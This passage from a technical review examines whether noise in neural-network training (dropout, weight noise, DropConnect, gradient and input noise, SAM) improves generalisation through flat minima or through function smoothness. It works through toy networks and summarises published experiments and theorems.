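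In the simplest case, the student has two hidden units and the teacher has one. Each of the student's weight vectors is a multiple of the teacher's vector plus a random part from fitting noise. Without dropout, both units learn from the same examples, so their random parts are similar and add up in the output. With dropout, each unit sometimes learns alone, so the random parts are less correlated and partly cancel. Each unit also received fewer updates and so aligned less well with the teacher, but the cancellation outweighed this and test error fell substantially.

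Mori and Mignacco derived the best dropout rate for the early part of training. With a step size of α, dropout helps only if

σ² > M × (2/((4K − 1)α) − 1/3)

For two student units, one teacher unit and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.24. With α = 1, some dropout helps even without label noise, and their formula gives a best drop probability of about 9%. This probability rises to about 66% when σ² = 1, three times the variance of the teacher's own output.

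These rates assume a fixed step size. If one tunes it together with the dropout rate, the best early choice is no dropout, so in this phase dropout only makes up for steps that are too large. Later in training, too much dropout stops student units from specialising in different teacher units. Little or no dropout is then best when label noise is low, but heavy dropout gives lower error when it is high, even though the units never specialise.

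The benefit comes from how errors combine across hidden units and does not require a flat minimum. The student never reuses an example, so there is no fixed training set to fit perfectly and no valley in the loss to move along. The theory covers only in-distribution error, not error under distribution shift.

### Interleaved input noise in image classifiers

The most direct recent evidence on shifted error comes from image classifiers. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) alternated five passes through the data on clean images with one pass on noisy images. They used either Gaussian noise or impulse noise, which sets random pixel values to their minimum or maximum. To keep training stable, they scaled the noisy updates to 0.4 times the size of recent clean ones.

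They tested the networks on clean images, on images with 15 kinds of corruption such as blur, snow and noise, and on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of familiar objects. For each network, the table gives the error percentages for SAM and for whichever type of training noise did better on corrupted images.

| Network and data | Training | Clean | Corrupted | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
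| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 25.7 | 52.6 | – |
| | Gaussian noise | 24.9 | 47.5 | – |
| | SAM | 25.0 | 52.3 | – |
| | SAM and Gaussian noise | 24.8 | 46.3 | – |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | Ordinary | 25.8 | 89.1 | 63.2 |
| | Impulse noise | 25.1 | 87.3 | 61.8 |
| | SAM | 24.9 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| | SAM and impulse noise | 24.8 | 84.8 | 60.5 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | Ordinary | 20.1 | 69.5 | 55.9 |
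| | Gaussian noise | 19.5 | 66.1 | 53.8 |
| | SAM | 17.5 | 63.9 | 50.5 |
| | SAM and Gaussian noise | 17.4 | 63.1 | 50.2 |

On CIFAR-100, SAM and input noise lowered clean error by about the same amount, but on corrupted images input noise lowered error by 5.1 points and SAM by only 0.3. This would be expected if smoothness in the inputs protects against corruption and flatness in the weights doesn't. Some of input noise's gain came from testing on noise similar to the training noise, but 3.9 points remained when Wiemann and colleagues left out the noise corruptions. The CIFAR-100 pattern is not general, however, because SAM did better than input noise on all three tests in the vision transformer, including ImageNet-R.

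Smoothing could also increase the error on clean images. Without the scaling of noisy updates, Gaussian noise lowered the error on corrupted CIFAR-100 images further, to 43.1%, but raised the error on clean images to 27.6%, higher than with ordinary training.

Wiemann and colleagues suggest that the gains come mainly from noisy passes pushing the weights out of sharp minima, rather than from smoothing alone. This is the flat-minima explanation, but they report no measurements of curvature in the weights that would test it.

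### Curvature in the inputs and in the weights

Gaussian input noise penalises the curvature of the loss with respect to the inputs, whereas SAM and weight noise act on its curvature with respect to the weights. The network a·b·x illustrates the difference. With the target held fixed, the second derivative of its loss with respect to x is (ab)², which is 16 everywhere in the valley ab = 4. Moving from (a, b) = (4, 1) to (2, 2) more than halves the plain curvature with respect to the weights but does not change the function or its error under any shift.

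Cicek and Soatto (2018), in *Input and Weight Space Smoothing for Semi-supervised Learning*, found a similar separation in trained classifiers. They trained three networks, with 1,000, 2,500 and 10,000 units per layer, to be insensitive to small changes in a two-dimensional input. The three learned almost identical functions. But when Cicek and Soatto changed the weights step by step to increase the loss, the larger networks withstood more steps.

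In practice the two kinds of curvature often fall together, and the perfect-fit identity helps to explain why. At a perfect fit, plain curvature equals the average squared gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, noticed that the first layer ties this gradient to the input gradient. Let W be the matrix of first-layer weights and g the gradient of the output with respect to Wx. The gradient with respect to W is gxᵀ, and the gradient with respect to x is Wᵀg. Both contain g, so

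average of ‖∇ₓf(xᵢ)‖² ≤ (‖W‖²/min ‖xᵢ‖²) × plain curvature

where ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch a vector. Low curvature therefore guarantees a smooth function at the training inputs, provided that the first-layer weights are not too large and no input is close to zero. For a·b·x with inputs of 1 and −1, the right-hand side is b²(a² + b²). This is 17 at (4, 1) and 32 at (2, 2), while the true value is 16 at both, so the guarantee is weaker at the flatter point.

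Ma and Ying also compared image classifiers trained with different step sizes and batch sizes, and found that the sizes of the two gradients were strongly correlated. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) points out that the inequality alone cannot explain this correlation, because of the factor multiplying the curvature.

The two views are even closer for dropout. In the main network, dropout's explicit penalty is proportional to the part of weight-relative curvature that comes from the output weights. By that measure, dropout flattens the loss and limits the hidden units' contributions at the same time, without either effect causing the other. Camuto and colleagues also accept that noise on hidden units tends to lead to wider minima, though they call the link between wide minima and low error contentious.

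The smoothing and flat-minima views still lead to different predictions. If noise works by smoothing the function, a penalty on the Jacobian should reproduce most of its benefit, and lowering plain curvature without changing the function should not help. Gradient noise should also help much less than dropout, because it adds no explicit penalty. If flat minima explain the benefit, gradient noise should help too, as long as it moves the weights to flatter regions.

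They also differ on distribution shift. Smoothness limits how much a prediction changes when an input changes slightly, so in the heating example it should help with a slightly faulty thermometer. Smoothness alone is no reason to expect better predictions for a record cold winter. If heating demand rises steeply as the temperature falls, a penalty on steep functions could make those predictions worse.

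## The view that flatness is an unreliable guide

Critics of the common explanation can accept that noise helps, and even that it leads training to flatter minima, but they doubt that flatness reliably indicates low error on new data. Some of their arguments concern how people measure flatness, and others concern networks that are as flat as possible and still predict poorly on new data.

### Rescaling the weights

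Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, started from the fact that a ReLU network can compute the same function with many different weights. Multiplying every first-layer weight by a positive number and dividing every second-layer weight by the same number leaves all outputs unchanged. The move from (4, 1) to (2, 2) in a·b·x is such a rescaling, which is why it more than halves plain curvature without affecting error under distribution shift.

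Rescaling can also raise curvature without limit. At (400, 0.01), the same function has a plain curvature of about 160,000. Dinh and colleagues proved that if a minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network has a nonzero Hessian, rescaling the weights can push the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, and therefore its trace, above any chosen number without changing the function. So every such network that does well on new data has a very sharp equivalent that does equally well.

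Rescaling also causes problems for other measures of flatness. Keskar and colleagues measure the largest rise in loss near the final weights. If rescaling makes the first layer's weights small enough, the area searched includes the point where they are all zero. There the network's output is constant and the loss is usually high, so the minimum looks sharp. Another measure, similar to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's, is the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss stays low. This region extends forever along the valley of rescaled weights, so every minimum has infinite volume and counts as equally flat.

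Rescaling can flatten a network only so far, though. Since a² + b² is never less than 2|ab|, plain curvature in the valley ab = 4 cannot fall below 8. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) makes the same point about the largest eigenvalue, and *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) derives a lower bound for deep networks without nonlinearities. Defenders of flatness can therefore compare functions at their flattest weights, but only once they have fixed how the network is parameterized. Dinh and colleagues note that some networks store each weight vector as a length and a separate direction vector, whose own length has no effect. Rescaling the direction vector can then make any minimum arbitrarily flat or sharp.

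They also warn that the gradient with respect to the inputs depends on how the inputs are represented, a warning that applies to the smoothing view too. In the heating example, switching the thermometer from Celsius to Fahrenheit divides the slope by 1.8 without changing the predictions.

*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives an early reply by comparing each eigenvalue of the Hessian with the strength of the penalty on the weights. Rescaling the weights changes the model unless the penalty is rescaled too, and when both are rescaled, their effects on this comparison cancel. But the reply applies only to training that penalizes the weights, which plain squared-error training does not.

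### Measures that ignore rescaling

Most defenders changed the measure instead. Weight-relative curvature is one option, since it is 32 everywhere in the valley. *ASAM* (Kwon et al., 2021) applies a similar idea to SAM. It defines adaptive sharpness as the largest rise in loss from changing the weights, where the changes, each divided by the size of its weight, have a combined length of at most ρ. *SAMSON* (2022) explains that this allows larger changes to larger weights. For a·b·x with ρ = 0.1, the worst change increases both weights by about 7% and raises the loss by about 0.17 at every point in the valley.

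Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, proposed a measure that comes with a theory of why it should predict error. It applies to one layer. Let φ(x) be the features, meaning the values that enter the layer, and let w be the layer's weights. With a single output,

relative flatness = ‖w‖² × trace(H)

where H contains only the second derivatives with respect to w. Despite its name, a low value means flat. For the output layer of a·b·x it is a²b², or 16 throughout the valley. It is the same product that Zou and colleagues used in their bound on shifted error.

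The theory rests on a simple identity. For any matrix A,

w(φ + Aφ) = (w + wA)φ

so a proportional change to the features has the same effect as a proportional change to the weights. A network that tolerates changes to its weights must also tolerate changes to its features. At a minimum, random feature changes of relative size δ raise the loss by about δ²/2m times relative flatness, where m is the number of features. If new examples are slightly altered versions of training examples, low relative flatness then means low error on them.

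This argument assumes that the target stays the same when the features change slightly. That is reasonable for classifying photographs, since a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat. The assumption usually fails in regression. If the target is 4x and x grows by 10%, the target also grows by 10%, and the network 4x is still correct. Relative flatness still counts the change in output as an error. The flattest network by this measure has output weights of zero and predicts zero for every input.

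Petzka and colleagues tested the assumption on artificial two-class problems, using 100 data sets of 500 examples for each degree of class separation. The correlation between relative flatness and the gap between training and test error weakened as the classes moved closer together, and eventually vanished. They also point out that in linear regression, relative flatness reduces to the ridge penalty, a constant times ‖w‖².

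In their main experiment they trained a small image classifier to 110 different minima on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Relative flatness correlated with the gap more strongly than plain curvature and three other measures did. One of these three, the Fisher–Rao norm, reflects how the loss responds when all the weights grow or shrink together. It was the only other measure that ignores rescaling, and it had the weakest correlation of all. Ignoring rescaling removes one source of error from a measure but does not make it predictive. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) found that adaptive sharpness did not correlate well with test performance in modern classifiers either, and that sharper classifiers sometimes did better under distribution shift.

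Other changes besides rescaling also leave a network's function unchanged. Classifiers usually turn their outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives the same result when the same amount is added to every output. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) showed that such additions don't affect exact relative flatness but do affect a shortcut used in practice. The shortcut's value can grow without limit while the predictions stay the same, and standard conventions for writing down the weights double it on average. A regression network with one output has no softmax, so it avoids this particular problem.

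### Equally flat networks with opposite results

In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) asked whether the flattest networks that fit the training data always do well on new data, assuming an agreed measure of flatness. In their experiments, each input was a list of 30 numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the target was the product of the first two. They trained the networks on 100 examples with squared error but judged them by the sign of the output, so this is a classification task fitted by regression.

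They measured flatness by plain curvature. They searched for flat minima by running SAM on one example at a time, a version that earlier theory had linked to low plain curvature. All the networks had one hidden layer of ReLU units.

| Network | Do all the flattest networks do well? | Does SAM do well? |
|---|---|---|
| No constant terms | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
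| Constant terms in the hidden layer | No | No |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

Flatness is a reliable guide when the network has no constant terms. Low plain curvature then limits the size of the weights, and Wen and colleagues proved that the error of the flattest networks is roughly proportional to the number of inputs divided by the number of examples. They proved a similar result for batch normalisation, which divides each hidden unit's output by its typical size over the training set, but that proof needs a specially arranged training set. SAM succeeded without that arrangement, and the four largest hidden units it produced responded almost entirely to the first two inputs, the only ones that matter.

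Adding constant terms to the hidden layer removes the link between flatness and generalisation. A network can then give each training example its own hidden unit, which switches on only for that example. This memorising network fits all 100 examples and outputs zero for the other billion or so possible inputs.

The memorising network can also be as flat as a perfect fit can be. For a single example, let v be the output weights of the active hidden units and h their outputs. The example contributes 31‖v‖² + ‖h‖² to plain curvature, where 31 comes from the 30 inputs and the constant term. A perfect fit requires v·h = y, so the contribution is at least 2√31 × |y|, or about 11.1. The memorising network reaches this minimum once its weights are suitably scaled. A network with four hidden units, one for each combination of the first two inputs, is right everywhere and reaches the same minimum,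 so the two networks have the same plain curvature.

Weight-relative curvature does not reliably separate memorising networks from correct ones either. It is about 205 for a memorising network whose units respond only to their exact training examples, and 4 for the correct four-unit network that Wen and colleagues constructed. But if each memorising unit has a threshold just high enough to exclude the other 99 training examples, weight-relative curvature falls to about 1.9 on average for random training sets. The memorising network is then flatter than the correct one by this measure, but on new inputs it is still barely better than always predicting zero.

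Training with constant terms went wrong in practice too. SAM reached much lower plain curvature than gradient descent with weight decay but did much worse on new data, and got worse still after 4,000 passes through the training set. The same happened with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU.

The most surprising result came from networks with layer normalisation, which divides the hidden outputs for each input by their combined length. Memorising networks and correct networks again both have the lowest possible curvature, yet this time SAM found networks that were almost perfect on new data. A preference for low curvature cannot explain that, so something else about the training must have favoured the correct networks. Wen and colleagues do not know what it was. If an experiment uses SAM to test the value of flatness and error falls, the cause may therefore be some other effect of the algorithm.

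The failures also occur outside ReLU networks. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) constructs convex problems, where every minimum is global, and shows that their flat solutions fail on new data while their sharp solutions do perfectly.

### Regression with continuous inputs

Wen and colleagues' experiments use an artificial task whose inputs are lists of 1 and −1, unlike most regression inputs. In *Flatness and Generalization*, Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) defend flatness for more ordinary regression. Their inputs are normally distributed, the target depends on only a few directions in the input space, and the network has one hidden layer without constant terms. They compare functions using the flattest weights that produce each one, which removes the effect of rescaling.

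They prove that some bad networks stay sharp however they are rescaled. If the hidden units of a ReLU network point away from the directions that matter, the network's plain curvature is at least about √n times the lowest possible value, where n is the number of examples. They also prove that the flattest networks have low error if the targets contain very little noise. The limit on noise is strict. In their experiments, with 500 examples and 5,000 hidden units, its standard deviation was at most about 0.0006.

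Those experiments partly agreed with the theory. The flattest networks had low error when the target was a sum of five simple functions, but not when it was a single ReLU function.

Two gaps limit this defence. First, the theorems hold with high probability for one network at a time, not for all networks at once, so they need not hold for a trained network, whose weights depend on the examples. Second, Vardhan and colleagues argue that the memorising construction fails for normally distributed inputs, because it needs every training example to be a corner of the smallest convex shape containing them all. But when there are no more examples than input dimensions, as in their theory, normally distributed examples are almost certain to meet this condition, so the construction still works if the network has constant terms.

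Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, studied regression networks with constant terms and found something close to memorisation in practice. They measured flatness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, because gradient descent with step size α can settle only where this is at most 2/α. Large steps therefore force training towards flat solutions. In one of their simulations with many inputs, training produced a flat network with a mean squared error of about 1.105, while adding a penalty on squared weights reduced the error to about 0.055. The flat network's hidden units had large weights but were active on very few examples, so each unit added little to the average curvature, however badly it behaved elsewhere.

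Liang and colleagues prove that flat networks generalise given enough data, but the amount needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs d. In the worst case, error falls no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)), where n is the number of training examples. Halving this bound takes 32 times as many examples with nine inputs, and about 33,000 times as many with 29. Flatness could therefore be a reasonable guide for a network with one or two inputs but a poor one for a network with thirty.

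### Sharper networks with lower error

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) argues that curvature mostly reflects the function a network has learned. Some functions need more precise weights than others, so a difficult task may require a sharp minimum.

Mason-Williams and colleagues begin with standard test functions from optimisation. Himmelblau's two-variable function has four minima, all with a value of zero, but the trace of its Hessian ranges from 108 to 204.5 across them. The flattest of the four is no better an answer than the others. The trace differs more between functions. It is 4 at the minimum of the Sphere function and 1,002 at the minimum of Rosenbrock's. These figures describe curvature in the functions' own variables, not in the weights of a network. They therefore also trained networks to approximate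 the functions, a regression task, and found that sharper functions tended to produce sharper minima.

The network a·b·x shows the same effect. If the target changes from 4x to 8x, the lowest possible plain curvature doubles from 8 to 16, even though both fits are perfect. Comparing curvature between tasks is therefore uninformative, but this does not show that curvature is uninformative among networks trained on the same data.

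The next experiment was a classification task with 100 points on two circles, one inside the other. They trained 100 networks at each of ten distances between the circles, and every network classified all the training and test points correctly. As the circles moved closer together, the minima became sharper by both the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness. Training on random labels made them far sharper still. Sharpness can thus be a sign of either memorisation or a correct boundary that is tight.

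The large experiments used three types of image classifier on three sets of photographs. For each setting, ten networks were trained without regularisation, then trained again from the same starting weights with weight decay, SAM or data augmentation (random rotation and cropping of the training images). The table gives averages for one type, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10. Calibration error is the gap between how confident a classifier is and how often it is right.

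| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) | Calibration error | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 72.0 | 58.6 | 0.186 | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1 | 58.6 | 0.174 | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4 | 66.3 | 0.108 | 0.107 | 75 |
| Augmentation | 88.6 | 68.8 | 0.077 | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8 | 71.4 | 0.014 | 5.57 | 4,971 |

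The flattest networks were the worst on nearly every measure, and the best networks were more than a hundred times as sharp. Even networks trained with SAM ended at sharper minima. An earlier workshop paper, *Explicit Regularisation, Sharpness and Calibration* (Mason-Williams, Ekholm and Huszár, 2024), reported that well-calibrated classifiers typically sit at sharper minima than their baselines.

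The pattern has exceptions. On TinyImageNet, a set with more classes, SAM raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and slightly lowered the Fisher–Rao norm. On CIFAR-10, SAM with a very small radius produced networks that were flatter and slightly more accurate than the unregularised ones, while a very large radius produced sharp networks with an accuracy of only 62.9%. Among networks trained without regularisation, flatter ones tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy, but this trend reverses when networks from different training methods are pooled.

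The two measures also disagree. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained the same classifier on completely random labels and measured its sharpness on the correctly labelled images. This useless network is about 50 times as sharp as the best one in the table by the Fisher–Rao norm, but about 100 times flatter by relative flatness, which is 47. Both measures are unaffected by the rescaling that Dinh and colleagues described, so rescaling cannot explain the disagreement.

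Another reason not to carry the image results over to regression is that classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, a loss whose curvature depends on confidence. With two classes and a probability p on the correct one, its second derivative with respect to the network's output is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.0001 at p = 0.9999. A classifier can therefore look flat simply because it is overconfident on its training images. The unregularised networks fitted their training images perfectly and had the worst calibration, while the augmented ones stopped at 98% to 99% training accuracy. This effect alone may account for some of the difference in sharpness. Under squared error the corresponding second derivative is always 1, so a regression network cannot become flat by growing more confident.

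## What each kind of noise does to the weights in theory

The flat-minima view assumes that noise leads training to lower curvature, and its critics often accept this. Shalova and colleagues provide a way to check it mathematically, at least for small steps and small noise. Three of the four kinds of noise push the weights steadily along the valley of minima, and each lowers a measure of curvature. But the three don't all lower the same measure, and lowering one measure can raise another.

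### Fast descent and slow drift

Shalova and colleagues write all kinds of training noise in one form. Let η be a list of independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², drawn afresh at each step. Let L̂(w, η) be the loss with this noise in it, so that L̂(w, 0) is the ordinary loss L(w). Noisy gradient descent is then

w ← w − α∇L̂(w, η)

Expand the gradient in powers of η and average over the noise. Terms with a single factor of η average to zero, and the average step is approximately

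−α∇L(w) − ασ²∇R(w), where R(w) = ½ Σᵢ ∂²L̂/∂ηᵢ² at η = 0

To leading order, the explicit penalty is σ²R, where R is half the sum of the second derivatives of the noisy loss with respect to the noise.

The first term is much larger away from the valley, and it brings the weights down to the valley in a number of steps proportional to 1/α. In the valley, ∇L is zero, so the second term moves the weights, however small it is. If it pushes them slightly out of the valley, the first term pushes them back, so the weights drift along the valley in the direction that lowers R fastest. Shalova and colleagues prove that as α and σ shrink to zero, the path of the weights converges to this smooth, deterministic drift. The drift takes about 1/(ασ²) steps to move the weights a noticeable distance.

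For some kinds of noise R is constant, so there is no such drift and the random kicks alone determine what happens. Each kick has variance α²σ², so their sum reaches a noticeable size only after about 1/(α²σ²) steps. With a step size of α = 0.1 and a noise variance of σ² = 0.01, the drift takes about 1,000 steps and the kicks take about 10,000, and the gap widens as the step size shrinks.

The random choice of training batches moves the weights even more slowly. At a perfect fit the gradient is zero for every example, so the choice of batch makes no difference. Shalova and colleagues prove this for a version of batch sampling that includes each example independently, and find no movement on either time scale. They also show that batch sampling leaves the penalties of dropout and DropConnect unchanged, so the formulas for full-batch training still apply. So Keskar and colleagues' argument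 that batch noise pushes weights out of narrow basins gives no reason to expect it to move them within a valley of perfect fits.

### Small steps, small noise and a perfect fit

The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth and exactly zero throughout the valley, and that the weights start close enough for plain gradient descent to reach the valley. The positive eigenvalues of the Hessian must also stay bounded away from zero along the valley. ReLU is not smooth at zero, so the theorem covers ReLU networks only in regions where no hidden unit switches on or off at a training input. For dropout, Shalova and colleagues use a smooth function similar to ReLU, equal to ze^(−1/z) for positive z. The drift moves the weights toward a local minimum of R, which may not be where R is lowest in the valley.

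Ordinary dropout is a poor match for the small-noise condition. Its factors have variance σ² = p/(1−p), so a variance of 0.01 means dropping about 1% of the units, when people usually drop 20% to 50%. In the network a·b·x with target 4x, dropout turns the average loss into

½(ab − 4)² + (σ²/2)(ab)²

which is lowest at ab = 4/(1 + σ²). With 1% dropout the product settles at 3.96, close to the valley. With 50% dropout it settles at 2, and the trained network predicts only half the target. More hidden units reduce the problem: if n units share the output equally, the total settles at 4/(1 + σ²/n), or 3.92 for fifty units at 50% dropout. The penalty formula itself is exact at any drop probability in a network with one hidden layer, because the loss is quadratic in the dropout factors. At high rates, though, training no longer moves along a valley of perfect fits.

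The penalty also isn't always useful. *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (2025) tests drop probabilities from 0.1 to 0.4 on a network trained on another network's outputs. Plain gradient descent outperformed dropout, and the harm came from the noise that dropout adds when the network computes its output.

### The penalty for each kind of noise

**Weight noise** is added to the weights, so L̂(w, η) = L(w + η). Differentiating with respect to the noise is then the same as differentiating with respect to the weights, which makes R half the plain curvature.

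**DropConnect** has L̂(w, η) = L(w ⊙ (1 + η)). By the chain rule, each derivative with respect to ηⱼ brings out a factor wⱼ, which gives

R(w) = ½ Σⱼ wⱼ² ∂²L/∂wⱼ²

This is half the weight-relative curvature. The formula is right for small, normally distributed factors. Ordinary DropConnect sets weights to zero, which is a large change even when it is rare, and Shalova and colleagues need a separate proof for it. They find

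R(w) = w·∇L(w) + Σⱼ [L(w with wⱼ set to zero) − L(w)]

In the valley, L and ∇L are both zero, so R is the sum, over all weights, of the loss from deleting that weight alone. If the loss is exactly quadratic in each weight, this sum again equals half the weight-relative curvature. In a ReLU network, the two can differ because deleting an incoming weight may switch a unit on or off for some examples.

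**Dropout** on the main network gives the penalty on squared contributions that the smoothing view relies on. R is half the weight-relative curvature that comes from the output weights.

**Gradient noise** adds η to the gradient ∇L(w), so the noisy loss is L̂(w, η) = L(w) + w·η. Its second derivatives with respect to η are zero, so R is also zero and the weights do not drift on the 1/(ασ²) scale.

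### One hidden unit

On a·b·x these penalties lead to quite different behaviour. Under weight noise the average loss is exactly

½(ab − 4)² + (σ²/2)(a² + b²) + σ⁴/2

For small steps, the difference a² − b² then shrinks by a factor of about 1 − 2ασ² per step. It starts at 15 at the point (4, 1) and falls to about 2 after 1/(ασ²) steps. By then the weights are near (2.3, 1.8), and plain curvature has fallen from 17 to about 8.3. The weights keep moving towards (2, 2), the flattest point. Their final product is 4 − σ² instead of 4, so the flattening slightly reduces accuracy on the training data.

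A step size of 0.1 is too large for this calculation. Gradient descent becomes unstable at (4, 1) once α exceeds 2/17, or about 0.12, and the theory applies only when α is well below that limit. With α = 0.01 and σ² = 0.01, the move to (2.3, 1.8) takes about 10,000 steps.

A network trained with dropout or DropConnect does not drift along the curve ab = 4 on this time scale, because both penalties depend only on the product ab. A network that starts at (4, 1) therefore keeps its plain curvature of 17. R is 8 everywhere on the curve for dropout. For DropConnect it is 16, because deleting either weight makes the output zero and gives a loss of 8.

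Gradient noise makes the weights wander. For small steps, the long-run density of the weights is proportional to exp(−L/T), where T = ασ²/2. To see what this means along the valley, describe each pair of positive weights by the product c = ab and the position u = ½ln(a/b), which is 0 at (2, 2) and about 0.69 at (4, 1). A small area da db equals dc du exactly, so the density in the new coordinates is

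exp(−(c − 4)²/2T)

This does not depend on u, so every value of u is equally likely. Since u can take any value, the weights never settle into a stable distribution. Starting from (4, 1), u typically changes by about 0.24 in 1/(α²σ²) steps, which raises or lowers a by roughly a quarter and moves b in the opposite direction.

Plain curvature equals 8cosh(2u) in the valley, so it rises steeply in both directions from the flattest point. In this network, gradient noise therefore raises plain curvature on average as it spreads the weights out. The average rises at a rate of 128/(a² + b²)² per 1/(α²σ²) steps, which is 2 at (2, 2) and 0.44 at (4, 1).

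Shalova and colleagues' equation for gradient noise does include a term that pushes the weights towards flatter points, where the product of the Hessian's positive eigenvalues is lower. (They print a coefficient of ½ for this term, but their formula for the limit map implies ¼, which is also the value that makes u uniform.) If we measure distance along the valley in weight space instead of by u, the weights spend about 1.5 times as long per unit of length near (2, 2) as near (4, 1). But the sharp parts of the valley are so much longer that this does not keep the weights in the flat part.

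### Two hidden units

With two hidden units, the output is a₁b₁x + a₂b₂x, and the products a₁b₁ and a₂b₂ must add up to 4. Dropout's penalty is (σ²/2) times the sum of the products' squares, so dropout makes the products equal. If they start near 4 and 0, the sum of squares falls from about 16 to 8. The second unit has to start slightly above zero, because a unit whose weights are both exactly zero gets no gradient. DropConnect also makes the products equal.

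Suppose that each unit is balanced, with aⱼ = bⱼ. Plain curvature is then twice the sum of the products, or 8, no matter how that sum is split among the units. Dropout leaves it at 8 while halving weight-relative curvature. Weight noise has no effect here, because plain curvature is already at its minimum.

If the units are not balanced, the two kinds of noise can work against each other. Let the first unit start at (4, 1) and the second near (0, 0). Dropout preserves aⱼ² − bⱼ² for each unit in the small-step limit, which determines where the weights end up. The table shows the result of training with dropout until the drift stops, then switching to weak weight noise.

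| Stage | First unit | Second unit | Products | Plain curvature | Weight-relative curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (4, 1) | near (0, 0) | 4 and 0 | 17 | 32 |
| After dropout | (3.91, 0.51) | (1.41, 1.41) | 2 and 2 | 19.5 | 16 |
| After weight noise | (1.68, 1.68) | (1.08, 1.08) | 2.84 and 1.16 | 8 | 18.8 |

Dropout halves weight-relative curvature but raises plain curvature. Adding weight noise then more than halves plain curvature but reverses part of dropout's reduction in weight-relative curvature. Dropout therefore appears to lead to sharper minima if an experimenter measures only plain curvature, and to flatter minima if they measure only weight-relative curvature.

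### When the valley contains different functions

Every network in the table computes 4x, so none of these changes can affect its error under any distribution shift. Noise can affect error under shift only if the valley contains networks that agree on the training data but disagree elsewhere.

The simplest example is a linear model with squared weights, where dropout on the inputs and noise on the weights give different penalties. The coefficient of input xⱼ is βⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ², where uⱼ and vⱼ are the trained weights, and every input is assumed to have a mean square of 1. Shalova and colleagues show that dropout on the inputs gives the ridge penalty, (σ²/2) Σ βⱼ². For weight noise, Orvieto and colleagues derive a penalty of 2σ² Σ (uⱼ² + vⱼ²). For given coefficients, the minimum of this penalty is 2σ² Σ |βⱼ|, which is the penalty of the lasso, a regression method that tends to set many coefficients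 to zero.

Suppose two inputs were always equal in training and the target is 4x₁. Dropout's penalty is 8σ² for the function 4x₁ and 4σ² for 2x₁ + 2x₂, so dropout leads to the second. The penalty from weight noise is 8σ² for both, so weight noise favors neither. As with input noise, the effect of dropout helps if the inputs become noisy and hurts if the correlation no longer holds. Lower plain curvature doesn't explain why dropout leads to the second function, since both functions can reach the same plain curvature.

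When perfect fits differ in their sums of absolute coefficients, the lasso penalty favours functions that use few inputs, which is useful if the target depends on only a few. Orvieto and colleagues find a related preference in linear networks with a hidden layer and several outputs, where weight noise favours low-rank weight matrices.

### Anticorrelated noise and the widening valley

Orvieto and colleagues compare anticorrelated noise, another form of weight noise, with ordinary independent noise on the widening valley ½v²‖u‖², where u has d entries. Every point with v = 0 is a minimum with curvature ‖u‖².

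They start at a sharp minimum with ‖u‖² = D and prove that, for suitably small steps and noise, the two kinds of noise move the average of ‖u‖² in opposite directions. With 32 or more entries in u, independent noise eventually raises this average to at least 4D. Anticorrelated noise lowers it to D/4 or less, though the noise has to be weaker when u has more entries. Their simulations with 100 entries agree with the theorem.

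Independent noise does so badly because its random kicks increase ‖u‖ faster than the gradient reduces it when u has many entries. If each kick has variance s² in every entry, the kicks raise ‖u‖² by ds² per step on average, where d is the number of entries in u. Only the gradient v²u counteracts this, and it is nonzero because the noise also moves v away from zero. For small steps, the gradient lowers ‖u‖² by only about s² per step. With one entry the two effects roughly cancel, but with a hundred entries the increase is much larger than the decrease. Gradient noise moves the weights towards sharp minima here because there are many more of them, as the number of ways to have a large ‖u‖ grows quickly with the number of entries.

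Orvieto and colleagues also give a more general theorem for anticorrelated noise, without assuming a valley. They add (σ²/2) times plain curvature to the loss and show that the squared gradient of this sum becomes small on average, up to an error of order σ³. However, a network that never moved along a valley would also satisfy this bound when the noise is small, because the squared gradient is only of order σ⁴ at any point in the valley, sharp or flat. The drift theorem better supports the claim that weight noise leads to flatter minima.

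### Exploding variance in wide networks

The exact formula for weight noise on a·b·x includes a term σ⁴/2 that is negligible for one hidden unit. With n linear hidden units it becomes nσ⁴/2, because each unit adds the product of two independent random numbers to the output. The useful part of the penalty does not grow this way. For a total product of 4, its minimum is 4σ² at any width. At σ² = 0.01, the extra term exceeds this minimum once the network has more than 800 units.

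In a linear network, the extra term does not depend on the weights, so it does not change which weights minimize the average loss. But the random variation in the output that produces this term also makes individual gradients vary so much that training may never get close to those weights. Orvieto and colleagues show that ReLU networks have the same problem.

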